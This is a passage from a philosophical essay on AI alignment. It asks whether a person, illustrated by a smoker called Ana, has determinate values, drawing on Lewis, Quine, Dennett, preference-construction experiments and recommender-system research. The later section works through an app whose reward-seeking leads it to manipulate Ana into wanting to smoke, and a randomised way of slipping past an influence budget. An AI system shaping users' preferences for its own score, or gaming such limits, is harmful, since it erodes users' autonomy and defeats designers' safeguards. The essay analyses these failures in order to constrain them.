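Lewis suspected that Manifestation should have a counterpart for desires, but did not see how to state it. This gap matters in Ana's case. When she says "I want to quit", she presumably shows that she believes she wants to quit, but people can be wrong about what they want.

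The order in which the interpreter applies the constraints might also matter. Lewis favours working out beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour to rationalise, then interpreting the language. On this approach, Ana's remark that she wants to quit starts out as one action among thousands, alongside all her trips to the shop. But Lewis doesn't insist on any order. If working in steps loses information, the imaginary interpreter can try every complete solution and keep those that fit best.

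### The rival readings of Ana

The table below shows how the constraints apply to the previous section's four explanations of why Ana smokes when a friend offers her a cigarette, and to a fifth, that her desires change during the day. Lewis allows for the fifth because he holds that beliefs and desires can vary with time.

| Reading | Good reasons for what she does | Charity | Her statement that she wants to quit |
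|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: she prefers smoking | yes | strained if she knows the risks | needs a special explanation, such as politeness |
| Anti-greedy: she does what she least wants | never | fails across her whole life | is itself something she least wants to say |
| Indifferent: she wants nothing | none | fails | has no reason behind it |
| Craving: she prefers to decline, but craving wins | not when craving wins | fits well | fits |
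| Shifting: she prefers smoking during a craving and health at other times | yes | fits roughly | fits if she says it between cravings |

The anti-greedy reading, on which Ana always does what she least wants, shows why the interpretation should cover a whole person. It fits a single evening quite well, because it implies that she would rather decline the cigarette, as she says. But the same planner has to explain the rest of her life, and it implies that she eats because she wants to be hungry and visits her mother because she can't stand her. The constraints exclude this reading, the one on which she wants nothing, and the mirror image of the craving reading.

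This is progress on the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann posed. Their argument that a machine might as well toss a coin works only if every reward function and its negative both remain possible. An interpreter who accepts Charity and Rationalization can rule out the negatives.

Each of the three remaining readings has a problem. On the greedy reading, the interpreter has to explain away what Ana says, though he could suppose that she tells doctors what they want to hear. On the craving reading, she acts without good reason on most evenings. If the interpreter fixes this by counting the craving as one of her desires, the craving reading becomes hard to distinguish from the shifting reading. The shifting reading fits best, but mainly because it doesn't settle what she wants overall. It gives what she wants at six o'clock and what she wants at nine, and anyone who needs a single utility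 function still has to decide how much weight to give each hour.

More knowledge of Ana's brain might not help much here. Suppose the interpreter finds that a learned cue sends her to the shop before she has thought about it, and that she barely enjoys the cigarette. Common sense lets us say both that she wanted a cigarette and that the craving made her buy it. Since the interpreter's constraints come from common sense, they might not favour either description.

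Charity also has a problem, because a doctor and a contented smoker may disagree about what Ana ought to desire. Lewis answers the complaint that Charity relies on mere opinion by asking whether we should rely on an opinion we do not hold. That is a fair reply to someone who must interpret Ana using only their own judgement, but it leaves open that part of the result may come from the interpreter. The version with common basic values reduces that part but does not remove it.

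In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later decided that he had stated the problem too individualistically. His example is a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. If a defect in one calculator stops the state from playing its usual role, the state still means what it means in other calculators of that model. Likewise, Karl has the desires that the best scheme for his kind assigns to his states, even if the scheme fits him badly.

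This supports the craving reading, because Ana may be in a state that leads most people to give something up, and that state could count as wanting to quit even though it never leads her to quit. But whether it counts depends on what her kind is. VanFrank and colleagues found in their survey that wanting to quit often leads smokers to try but seldom to succeed, so the state's usual role among smokers is less clear. Lewis accepts that there may be no single right choice of kind, and that desires may then be indeterminate for this reason too.

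### What happens when interpretations tie

Lewis thinks some indeterminacy is hard to deny. Different grammars may suit Karl's language equally well. And if no interpretation fits every constraint, different compromises between the constraints may give Karl different desires. Lewis calls this the indeterminacy of compromise. One of his examples is "the confused desires of a compulsive thief", and Ana's case is much the same.

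But he denies that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that the known constraints allow this, he writes, it would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, and the word fits, because he would treat any counterexample as a reason to look for another constraint. His hope has some basis, since he says his list may be incomplete. Whether he is right makes little difference for Ana, because no interpretation of her fits perfectly.

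W. V. O. Quine was much more willing to accept ties. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because the two are always present together. The linguist could point at an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but this would not help, since the words the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

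Noam Chomsky objected to Quine that theories in every science go beyond the evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that translation has a further problem. Even after we adopt one theory of nature and treat all the physical facts as settled, rival translations remain, and no further fact makes one of them right. Quine assumes here that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about how people are disposed to respond. Someone who also counts facts about the brain, as Lewis does, may find that fewer rival translations fit equally well. Still, Quine's reply suggests a useful test for values. We can suppose that every physical fact about Ana is known and then see whether different rankings still fit those facts.

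Some critics consider Quine's conclusion absurd because it would mean that even speakers have no determinate meaning to know. The corresponding conclusion about desire is easier to accept, since people sometimes can't tell what they want. It also matters more in practice, because a machine would treat Ana differently depending on how it ranks smoking and health, whereas hardly anything depends on whether the speaker means rabbits or rabbit parts.

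Quine's student Donald Davidson made the principle of charity central to interpretation, and Lewis quotes his aim of finding a person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". For Davidson, charity is meant to make people intelligible, and it still leaves the interpreter some freedom. If someone calls emeralds blue, we can take her to mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong about them. We have a similar choice when Ana says "I want to quit". We can take her to mean what most people would mean, in which case her purchases need explaining, or to mean only that quitting would be sensible, in which case nothing does.

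According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's view makes a person's beliefs indeterminate to the extent that several theories explain their behaviour equally well. But Davidson did not think this made beliefs or meanings unreal. He compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works for the scale of Ana's utility function but not for the greedy and craving readings, because no conversion formula turns a ranking with smoking first into one with health first.

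Daniel Dennett makes a similar objection to the comparison in *Real Patterns* (1991). He holds that a pattern really exists in some data if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every item. Suppose we record whether Ana bought cigarettes on each of 900 days, using one bit per day. The full list takes 900 bits. If she bought them on all but thirty days, we can instead send a short rule, "every day except these", followed by thirty day numbers. Each number takes ten bits, so the total is about 300 bits plus the rule. The pattern is real even though it has exceptions, and beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in what people do.

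Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do next. Each has a simple interpretation that usually predicts well, and each treats his failed predictions as noise. They can disagree even about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted, his interpretation still need not be better overall, because Jones may win just as many bets elsewhere. It may also be that neither can improve his interpretation by studying his mistakes. In that case, Dennett argues, no deeper fact settles which of them describes what she really believes and wants.

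Brown might read Ana as someone who wants to quit smoking and often lapses, while Jones reads her as someone who likes smoking and sometimes feels guilty. Brown expects her to take the pill and Jones expects her to refuse it. If she takes it, Jones can count this among the mistakes he allowed for, and the two readings may still predict her behaviour equally well. But they will not stay equal if his mistakes have a pattern. If he keeps predicting wrongly on days when she wears a nicotine patch, he can do better by borrowing Brown's idea that craving gets in her way. Dennett makes it believable that two readings of a person could stay equally good, but he doesn't show that this is true of Ana.

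He also insists that some interpretations are wrong. An interpreter can defend almost anything by adding excuses, for example that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, but the excuses soon become excessive. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test would count against excuses like the chocolates, but it may not settle whether Brown or Jones is right, since both of their readings of Ana are fairly simple.

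### Five choices that someone has to make

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar position while trying to design AI systems that avoid Goodhart's law. He came to think the problem is usually stated misleadingly, because it compares what a machine optimises with a person's "True Values", which he thinks people don't have. He describes humans as collections of atoms that behave like agents only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and argues that any values we infer from them depend on the theory we use to infer them.

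He lists five things that inferring someone's preferences depends on, and says that no single way of settling them is privileged:

1. The state of the environment. Ana behaves differently in a bar with friends who smoke than at home with a nicotine patch on.
2. The physical system whose preferences we infer. Someone has to say whether the nicotine in Ana's blood is part of her or something acting on her.
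3. The method of inference. An observer could assume that she chooses well, or model her craving separately.
4. The treatment of inconsistencies. Her purchases and her statements point in different directions.
5. The extrapolation to new situations. She has never considered the pill.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that these points show that someone's values are hard to infer, but don't show that there are none. He treats talk of beliefs and desires as a model with adjustable settings. It is trivially true that no setting is the correct one, because no such model describes a human perfectly. The interesting claim would be that no setting predicts the person well enough, and none of the five points rules out a setting that does. Steiner accepted that he needed to make his claim clearer, and said his main target was the assumption that people have an actual utility function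 against which we can check a machine's results.

Shimi's reply resembles Chomsky's objection to Quine, and Quine's test helps to assess it. If every physical fact about Ana is available, some of the five choices matter much less. The interpreter knows what she would do in every environment, so nobody has to choose which one to observe her in. He also doesn't need a method for discovering anything, only a standard for which interpretation is correct. On these points Shimi seems right.

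Inconsistencies are different, because the interpreter already knows everything about Ana's purchases, statements and cravings, and still has to balance them. This is Lewis's indeterminacy of compromise. The boundary of the physical system raises a related problem, because the craving reading looks much better if nicotine counts as an outside influence. Extrapolation falls in between. There may be a fact about what Ana would say if a nurse offered her the pill today, and a different fact about what she would say after a week of coughing. Someone still has to decide which fact bears on her values.

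Shimi asks whether any setting of the model is good enough, but the difficulty with Ana may be that several are. Steiner's list would then support the view that a person's values are partly determinate, without establishing that a person has no values. Steiner is right that different choices can give very different results, but some of those choices may be bad. For example, the constraints would exclude a method that interpreted Ana as wanting lung disease.

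One reader suggested to Steiner that the conflict might lie in the person instead of in the models. Someone facing a runaway trolley hesitates because he dislikes killing and also likes saving lives, and we can explain this without rival theories of him. Steiner accepted this wording for some purposes but pointed out that even a thermostat can be described in several ways, though it has no inner conflict. Ana seems to have both problems, because she is torn and there are several reasonable ways to describe how.

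### Whether anything could be misaligned with Ana

In another discussion, a reader told Steiner that there seems to be a fact about what you want overall, even if it is hard to predict. Steiner answered that this argument is not forceful when nobody can fit a unique utility function to human behaviour. The reader then objected that without such a fact, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with you, and so no alignment problem. Since there clearly is a problem, the argument goes, there must be a fact about what you want.

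The reader added that the trouble with fitting a unique function seems to affect only methods that use behaviour alone. Knowing that humans evolved, for example, tells us a lot about what they probably want. Steiner agreed, but only for someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, and learning that takes interpretation. The reader has a point, because Lewis's interpreter has far more evidence than behaviour alone. But extra evidence helps only if there is a fact for it to reveal, and whether there is one is the question at issue. Shimi drew a different conclusion from the possibility that there are no true values. He thought the difficulty would remain and perhaps get worse, because a designer would no longer have even an ideal target to aim at.

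There can be some facts about a person's values without a complete set of them, so the objection's conclusion that there are none doesn't follow. There may be no fact about whether Ana ranks quitting above smoking, but still a fact that she ranks both above lung disease. Steiner himself asks how to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard. He answers by comparing models of a person with one another, which he calls Relative Goodhart. Another answer is to count a claim about Ana's values as true when it holds on every admissible utility function.

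Lewis suggests something very close to this rule for cases where the best interpretations of Karl tie. We may credit Karl only with the attitudes on which they all agree or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns. The second option would have Ana rank health above smoking and smoking above health, so whatever a machine did about her cigarettes would go against one of her rankings. The first option is more useful here.

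Suppose just two utility functions are admissible for Ana.

| Outcome | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| She quits and is healthy | 1 | 0.7 |
| She goes on as she is | 0.8 | 1 |
| She gets lung disease | 0 | 0 |

A machine's action *a* is determinately misaligned if some other available action *b* has *u*(*b*) > *u*(*a*) for every admissible *u*. Giving Ana lung disease when the machine could have left her alone is determinately misaligned. So is giving her a risky treatment with a 50% chance of making her quit and a 50% chance of giving her lung disease. The treatment is worth 0.5 on *u*₁ and 0.35 on *u*₂, while leaving her alone is worth 0.8 and 1. The best outcome for her differs between the two functions, but leaving her alone is better than the treatment on both. The test only compares numbers within a single function, so the choice of scale doesn't affect it.

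The definition of "misaligned" requires a single better alternative, so that an action does not count as determinately misaligned when nobody could name what the machine should have done instead. Suppose the machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to help Ana quit or leave her as she is. The coin toss is worth 0.9 on *u*₁ and 0.85 on *u*₂. Helping her quit would be better on *u*₁, and leaving her alone would be better on *u*₂. The machine could therefore have done better on every admissible function, but no particular alternative is better on both. If "misaligned" meant "not the best available action", the coin toss would be determinately misaligned.

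This answer to the objection works only if the set of admissible functions is small enough. If the set contained both *u* and −*u*, no action could be determinately misaligned, because the two functions rank actions in opposite orders. Charity and Rationalization are therefore essential, because they exclude the reversed functions. On the construction view, nothing excludes any function until someone chooses a procedure, so most of the objection stands. A defender of construction can still say that a machine departs from the output of a chosen procedure, but that criticism is about whether the machine follows the procedure, not about Ana.

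It may be unclear which functions belong in the set. People will disagree about whether a function that gives very little weight to Ana's health is a defensible reading of her, and some verdicts will depend on the answer. The verdict on giving her lung disease for no reason doesn't depend on such borderline functions, and neither do the verdicts on most of the disasters people fear from misaligned AI. Verdicts on her everyday choices are much more likely to. If the admissible functions give different verdicts on the pill, they don't settle whether a machine should encourage her to take it. Its designer will need a further rule, such as having the machine tell her about the pill and leave the decision to her.

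## Evidence that asking people what they prefer helps to create the answer

A machine that tells Ana about the pill and leaves the decision to her may still influence what she prefers. It has to describe the pill somehow, and it may ask whether she would take it or what she would pay for it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that details like these can change people's answers. Many conclude that people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already had, so some of the preferences a researcher records for Ana may not have existed before the researcher asked.

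### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, compared two ways of finding out which of two bets a person prefers. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. A group of 173 male undergraduates chose the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and stated the lowest price they would sell it for.

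Anyone who prefers the safe bet should also ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences as equally strong in these pairs and the others, so indifference doesn't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic report the following answers for six pairs.

| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
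|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Careless mistakes could produce some mismatches even if every student had a single ranking. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that students made random slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *p* be the share of cases in which a student really prefers the safe bet, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the four shares in the table, reading across each row. The two error rates cancel out, leaving

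*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)) ≈ 0.29.

But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half. If *p* is one half, the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common, whatever the error rates. But one kind made up 42.5% of the answers and the other 3.1%.

Nobody in this experiment played for money, but 14 students in another did, after long individual instructions. The experimenter drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet if the offer was at least the student's price, so students did best by stating exactly what the bet was worth to them. Six of them still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes.

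Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards by too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the prize affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices. People presumably care about both, so choices seem to leave something out too, and neither method is obviously the accurate one. This counts against a reply that a defender of the determinate view could make, which is that choices reveal the real ranking while prices distort it.

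The interviews Lichtenstein and Slovic held afterwards bear on the question about Ana. They published part of one with a student who had three times chosen a safe bet over a long shot, but whose final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Someone could exploit these answers by selling him the long shot for 550, letting him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would lose 150 points and own neither bet, and the trader could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained such a scheme to students who did not want to change their answers. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed something after a little persuasion and three after hearing about the scheme. Two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt. The nine who changed their answers may have corrected a mistake, or they may have made up a consistent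 ranking because an experimenter told them they ought to have one.

The reversals have replicated well. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, for bets that on average win and for bets that on average lose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who doubted that the finding mattered for economics, ran their own experiments in 1979 and also found the reversals.

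### Arbitrary numbers and orderly prices

Armstrong and Mindermann used the effect of social security numbers on the prices people would pay as an example of a bias. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec treated the same kind of effect as evidence that people had no settled prices to begin with. They showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. A random draw decided whether a student really bought something, so the answers had consequences.

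In an experiment from "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), students said whether they would buy each of several products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, against $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet almost everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

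To explain this, Ariely and colleagues suppose that a person has a range of acceptable prices for a product instead of a single one. Say a student's range is $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one, and her number ends in 25. Nothing about her determines whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, but she has to answer. If she says yes, that answer sets a precedent, and she will now value both wines at $25 or more and the better one above the other. Her answers look as if they came from stable preferences, though a different number could have produced different answers that were just as orderly.

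A person's choices might satisfy every axiom needed to infer a utility function because she remembers her earlier answers and sticks to them. Her consistency would then be poor evidence that she had a ranking before the first question.

The students might simply not have known what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues next used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price. They played it to 132 people for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the least they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds of naming a price and sometimes hearing the sound.

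In a version with much longer sounds, 90 students also ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering that the milk has gone off. The arbitrary number changed the prices they asked for but had no detectable effect on this ranking. I think it's fair to conclude that the students knew how unpleasant the sound was and only lacked an idea of what that was worth in money. But the result still counts against a complete utility function, because a function over outcomes that include both money and noise has to specify how much of one makes up for the other, and the arbitrary number changed that.

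Attempts to repeat these experiments have given mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used computer-generated random numbers and asked students in a laboratory for the lowest price at which they would sell similar products (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, 2012). Correlations between the number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 over six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. Asking for buying prices produced correlations close to zero, and prices for lotteries showed no effect.

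Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One swallow doesn't make a summer* (2014), repeated part of the work on unpleasant sounds. They found an effect about half as large, according to the summary in *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), and treated this as a reason for caution about striking initial findings. Uri, Joe and Leif, the behavioural scientists behind the blog Data Colada, argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the new data were entirely consistent with the original and that Maniadis and colleagues had wrongly concluded that it failed to replicate.

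Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the results differed. In experiments with 392 undergraduates, they varied whether the number came from a social security card or a computer, and whether the study took place in a class or a laboratory. They found clear effects, near the middle of the range reported in earlier studies, but these variations did not explain the disagreement. The effects did depend on whether the numbers fell within the range of prices people would plausibly pay. Ariely and colleagues' account would predict this, since people asked about a price far outside their range already know whether they would pay it.

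Still, Yoon and colleagues note that field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of judgments, finds a large effect overall but smaller or no effects when the number is random or people have an incentive to answer carefully. The keyboard experiment had both features, so a tripling of prices is probably atypical. The evidence supports a smaller effect that varies a lot between settings.

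### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking people to explain their answers may not reveal which ones express a real preference. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces was more attractive. On some trials, they secretly swapped the pictures before asking people to explain their choice. People often failed to notice, and explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

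According to Lumen Learning's psychology textbook *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at the faces. With unlimited time, they still noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and most missed a swap even when the faces looked very different. Petter Johansson, who led the study, told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out that people had noticed but been afraid to say so.

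Later work, *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, extends the method from faces to investments and pensions. It reports that many people in earlier studies missed the manipulation even after researchers allowed for attention, engagement and social pressure. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a swap covertly. If they do, they may partly be failing to notice or report what they have detected, and could still hold their original preference.

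Even without that objection, choice blindness shows less about preferences than people sometimes think. Someone who picks the left-hand face and then defends the right-hand one did prefer the left-hand one a moment earlier, so the experiment casts doubt only on her explanation. In a follow-up that comes closer to showing that a preference can change, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. Kanwal and Tran also review older research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

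So if a researcher misread his notes and asked Ana why she had said she would refuse the pill, she might explain that she wants to quit by her own efforts. The explanation could be sincere, and she might even stick to it, but it would tell him little about what she wanted before he asked.

### Whether experience discovers preferences or creates them

Charles Plott drew a different lesson from experiments on inconsistent choice. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to pay attention before they can act on them. Preference reversals would then reflect inexperience, as when a student who has never sold a gamble gives odd prices at first. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a similar defence of standard economics, based on the claim that people with enough experience have fairly fixed preferences for common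 goods.

Answers that become stable with practice would not by themselves support Plott's account. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a middle position, common among researchers, that people construct preferences when they are new to a domain and come to have stable ones later. Both accounts predict that Ana will answer more consistently after a year on the pill. But if she was creating a preference, a different first experience of the pill could have left her with a different one, whereas if she was discovering a preference, she should have ended up with the same one.

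Ariely and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this test. They divided 53 students into small groups, and the students in each group bid the payment they would accept to hear the unpleasant sound. The three who asked for the least heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Before the auction, everyone in a group had considered hearing the sound for the same arbitrary amount, which was 10 cents in some groups and a dollar in others. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups did not move towards a common price. For a 60-second sound, bids averaged 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the dollar groups.

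This is weak evidence against discovery. Nine rounds in 25 minutes is little experience compared with years of buying groceries, and few people have any reason to learn what an irritating noise is worth to them. Maniadis and colleagues also found a smaller effect for sounds, which makes the result less secure. Plott could reasonably reply that the test should run much longer and concern something people care about. But no result could refute him if he attributes every preference that fails to settle to a lack of practice.

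Ana has no experience of the pill, but she has far more experience of cigarettes than anyone in these experiments had of gambles or noises. She has bought them for years, with real money and plenty of feedback, and she is still torn. Experience may have taught her what a cigarette is like without settling how much it matters compared with her health.

Some evidence for stable preferences comes from research on broad values. Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct preferences, but they cite research by Shalom Schwartz and others in which people in many cultures organise their values along the same few dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They also cite the World Values Survey, which finds differences between generations that correlate with how much economic security people had. Broad values evidently change more slowly than the price people will pay for a keyboard.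 But surveys of values also elicit preferences, and the wording and order of their questions affect the answers. We also cannot infer from a shared concern for security how Ana would trade a cigarette against a small risk of illness.

The results for the keyboard and the trackball fit the idea that people have fixed rankings and construct only the numbers, but the ranking of the bets depended on the question. The difference seems to be that one wine was better than the other in the respect that mattered to buyers, while each bet was better in one respect and worse in another. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report exceptions even to this, in studies where some people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

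The partly determinate view fits this pattern best. Ana's dislike of lung disease does not depend on how anyone asks about it, but the price she would pay for the pill probably does, within limits. If she would definitely pay $20 for a month's supply and definitely not $500, a researcher who records that range has learned something about her. One who records $140 has also helped to create the more precise figure. How she ranks health against smoking in general is harder to classify, because it is a trade-off but one she has thought about for years, and none of these experiments tested a conflict like that.

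### When the questioner gains from the answer

An experimenter who asks about a random number has no stake in the price a student names, but a company that runs a recommendation system often has a stake in how people respond, because it earns more when they are satisfied or keep watching. Kanwal and Tran point to evidence that such systems change people. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Both results make it hard to treat people's responses as independent of the system that collects them, though neither shows that anyone's deepest values changed.

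Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays fixed while the machine acts. Micah Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, where the person's current reward function is part of the situation and the machine's actions can change it. Kanwal and Tran build on their work. They write *x* for the state of the world, θ for the person's preferences, *b* for her beliefs, *a* for the machine's action and *m* for the way it presents information or asks questions. All three states then change together:

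(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

A small example shows why this creates an incentive to change people. Suppose an app earns a score each day for how satisfied Ana is with it. On any day she wants either to quit smoking or to smoke, and the app can help her quit, encourage her to smoke or do nothing.

| What the app does | Score if she wants to quit | Score if she wants to smoke |
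|---|---|---|
| Helps her quit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Encourages smoking | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Ana starts out wanting to quit smoking. Quitting is hard, so even good help leaves her only moderately satisfied, whereas anyone who wants a cigarette is easy to satisfy. For simplicity, assume that one day of encouragement to smoke makes her want to smoke from then on, and that her preference otherwise stays the same. Helping her quit scores 0.4 a day, or 12 over 30 days. Encouraging her to smoke scores 0.1 on the first day and 0.9 on each of the other 29, or 26.2 in total.

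More generally, let *h* be the daily score for helping an Ana who wants to quit, *c* the score for encouraging her on the first day, and *e* the score for encouraging her once she wants to smoke. Over *T* days, changing her pays if

(*T* − 1)(*e* − *h*) > *h* − *c*.

The right side is what the app loses on the first day, and the left side is what it gains afterwards. With these numbers, changing her gives a higher total from the second day on. Whenever the new preference is easier to satisfy than the old one, the change is worthwhile over a long enough period. A learning algorithm that tries different actions and keeps whatever raises the total could arrive at encouragement without the designers intending it.

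Whether the app has served Ana depends on which of her preferences one uses to judge it. These are the totals over 30 days.

| What the app does every day | Judged by her preference on each day | Judged by wanting to quit | Judged by wanting to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her quit | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Encourages smoking | 26.2 | 3 | 27 |
| Does nothing | 9 | 9 | 15 |

Ana approves afterwards of whichever she has had, help or encouragement. Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods differ in whether they favour her earlier or later preferences. As Kanwal and Tran summarise the analysis, inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences people show in demonstrations, so here it would help her quit. Training on human feedback favours later judgements, so it could reward the app for having changed her. An app that maximises only today's score would help her, because 0.4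 is more than 0.1, but it would still change her by accident if encouragement happened to please her more on the first day.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function. In the example, only inaction passes. Help scores 6 against inaction's 15 for an Ana who wants to smoke, and encouragement scores 3 against inaction's 9 for an Ana who wants to quit. The earlier test for determinate misalignment also compared actions on every function in a set, but that set contained only functions that were admissible for Ana as she is. The set here includes the reward function for a preference she would have only if the app gave it to her. If that function is left out, help passes. Someone therefore has to decide whether a preference counts when the machine would create it.

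Kanwal and Tran think it is impossible to stop machines from influencing people, so they propose limits on that influence. A machine should not increase conflict among a person's wants, goals and values, and she should endorse the result. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Some of these limits do little to protect Ana. If the app talked her out of wanting to quit, it would reduce her inner conflict, and she would endorse the change afterwards. It would break the rule about beliefs if it told her that her brand was harmless, but perhaps not if it only reminded her how much she enjoys smoking with friends.

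Their remaining limit deals with influence directly. It compares the preferences a person would have on average under the machine's policy π with those she would have under a baseline policy π₀:

Σ *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ *B*, summed over all days *t*,

where *d* measures the distance between preferences and *B* is the total influence allowed. A further limit, δ_max, applies to each day.

In Ana's case, let θ be 1 if she wants to quit and 0 if she wants to smoke, with doing nothing as the baseline. Encouraging her to smoke from the start changes θ by 1 on 29 days, so a budget of 5 rules it out. But the app could help her for 24 days, encourage her to smoke on day 25 and have five easy days at the end, for a total of 14.2 instead of 12. A daily limit below 1 prevents that. However, because the rule compares averages, the app could also make a random choice on the first day that gives a one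 in ten chance of encouraging her to smoke. Her average θ would then be only 0.1 below the baseline on each of the 29 days, or 2.9 in total, but in one case in ten she would lose her wish to quit.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is a sensible guard against manipulation but works badly when existing preferences come from addiction. If Ana had been a contented smoker, persuading her to quit would have used up the same budget as persuading her to smoke does now. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget to the designer, and say that these choices involve normative commitments.

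Their proposal also depends on a referent more than its name suggests. Within the limits, the machine is supposed to maximise what they call the person's true experienced well-being, which it can estimate but not observe. They count both satisfied preferences and objective aspects of a good life as part of this well-being. So the machine could be wrong about what it is supposed to maximise, even though the framework is built on the claim that interaction constructs preferences.

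A designer could try to avoid the problem by asking less. Armstrong's procedure relies partly on one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions meant to limit how far the person can be led towards an answer. That should help with Ana's wish to quit, which existed before anyone asked and which a machine could preserve or damage. The pill is different because her existing wants may not determine what she would pay for it. If a seller's machine first asks whether $400 sounds reasonable and she later agrees to $300, the machine may not have overridden any earlier preference. She would have to object that it chose the question for the seller's benefit, which she could do even if no price between $20 and $500 would have misdescribed her preferences.

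## Values as the pattern behind the brain's reward signals

Ana might take the pill, enjoy a month without cravings, and say she had never really wanted to smoke. People often talk about their values like this, for example when they decide that an old ambition was only a social script. Such remarks treat values as something a person can be wrong about, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people make up their preferences when asked.

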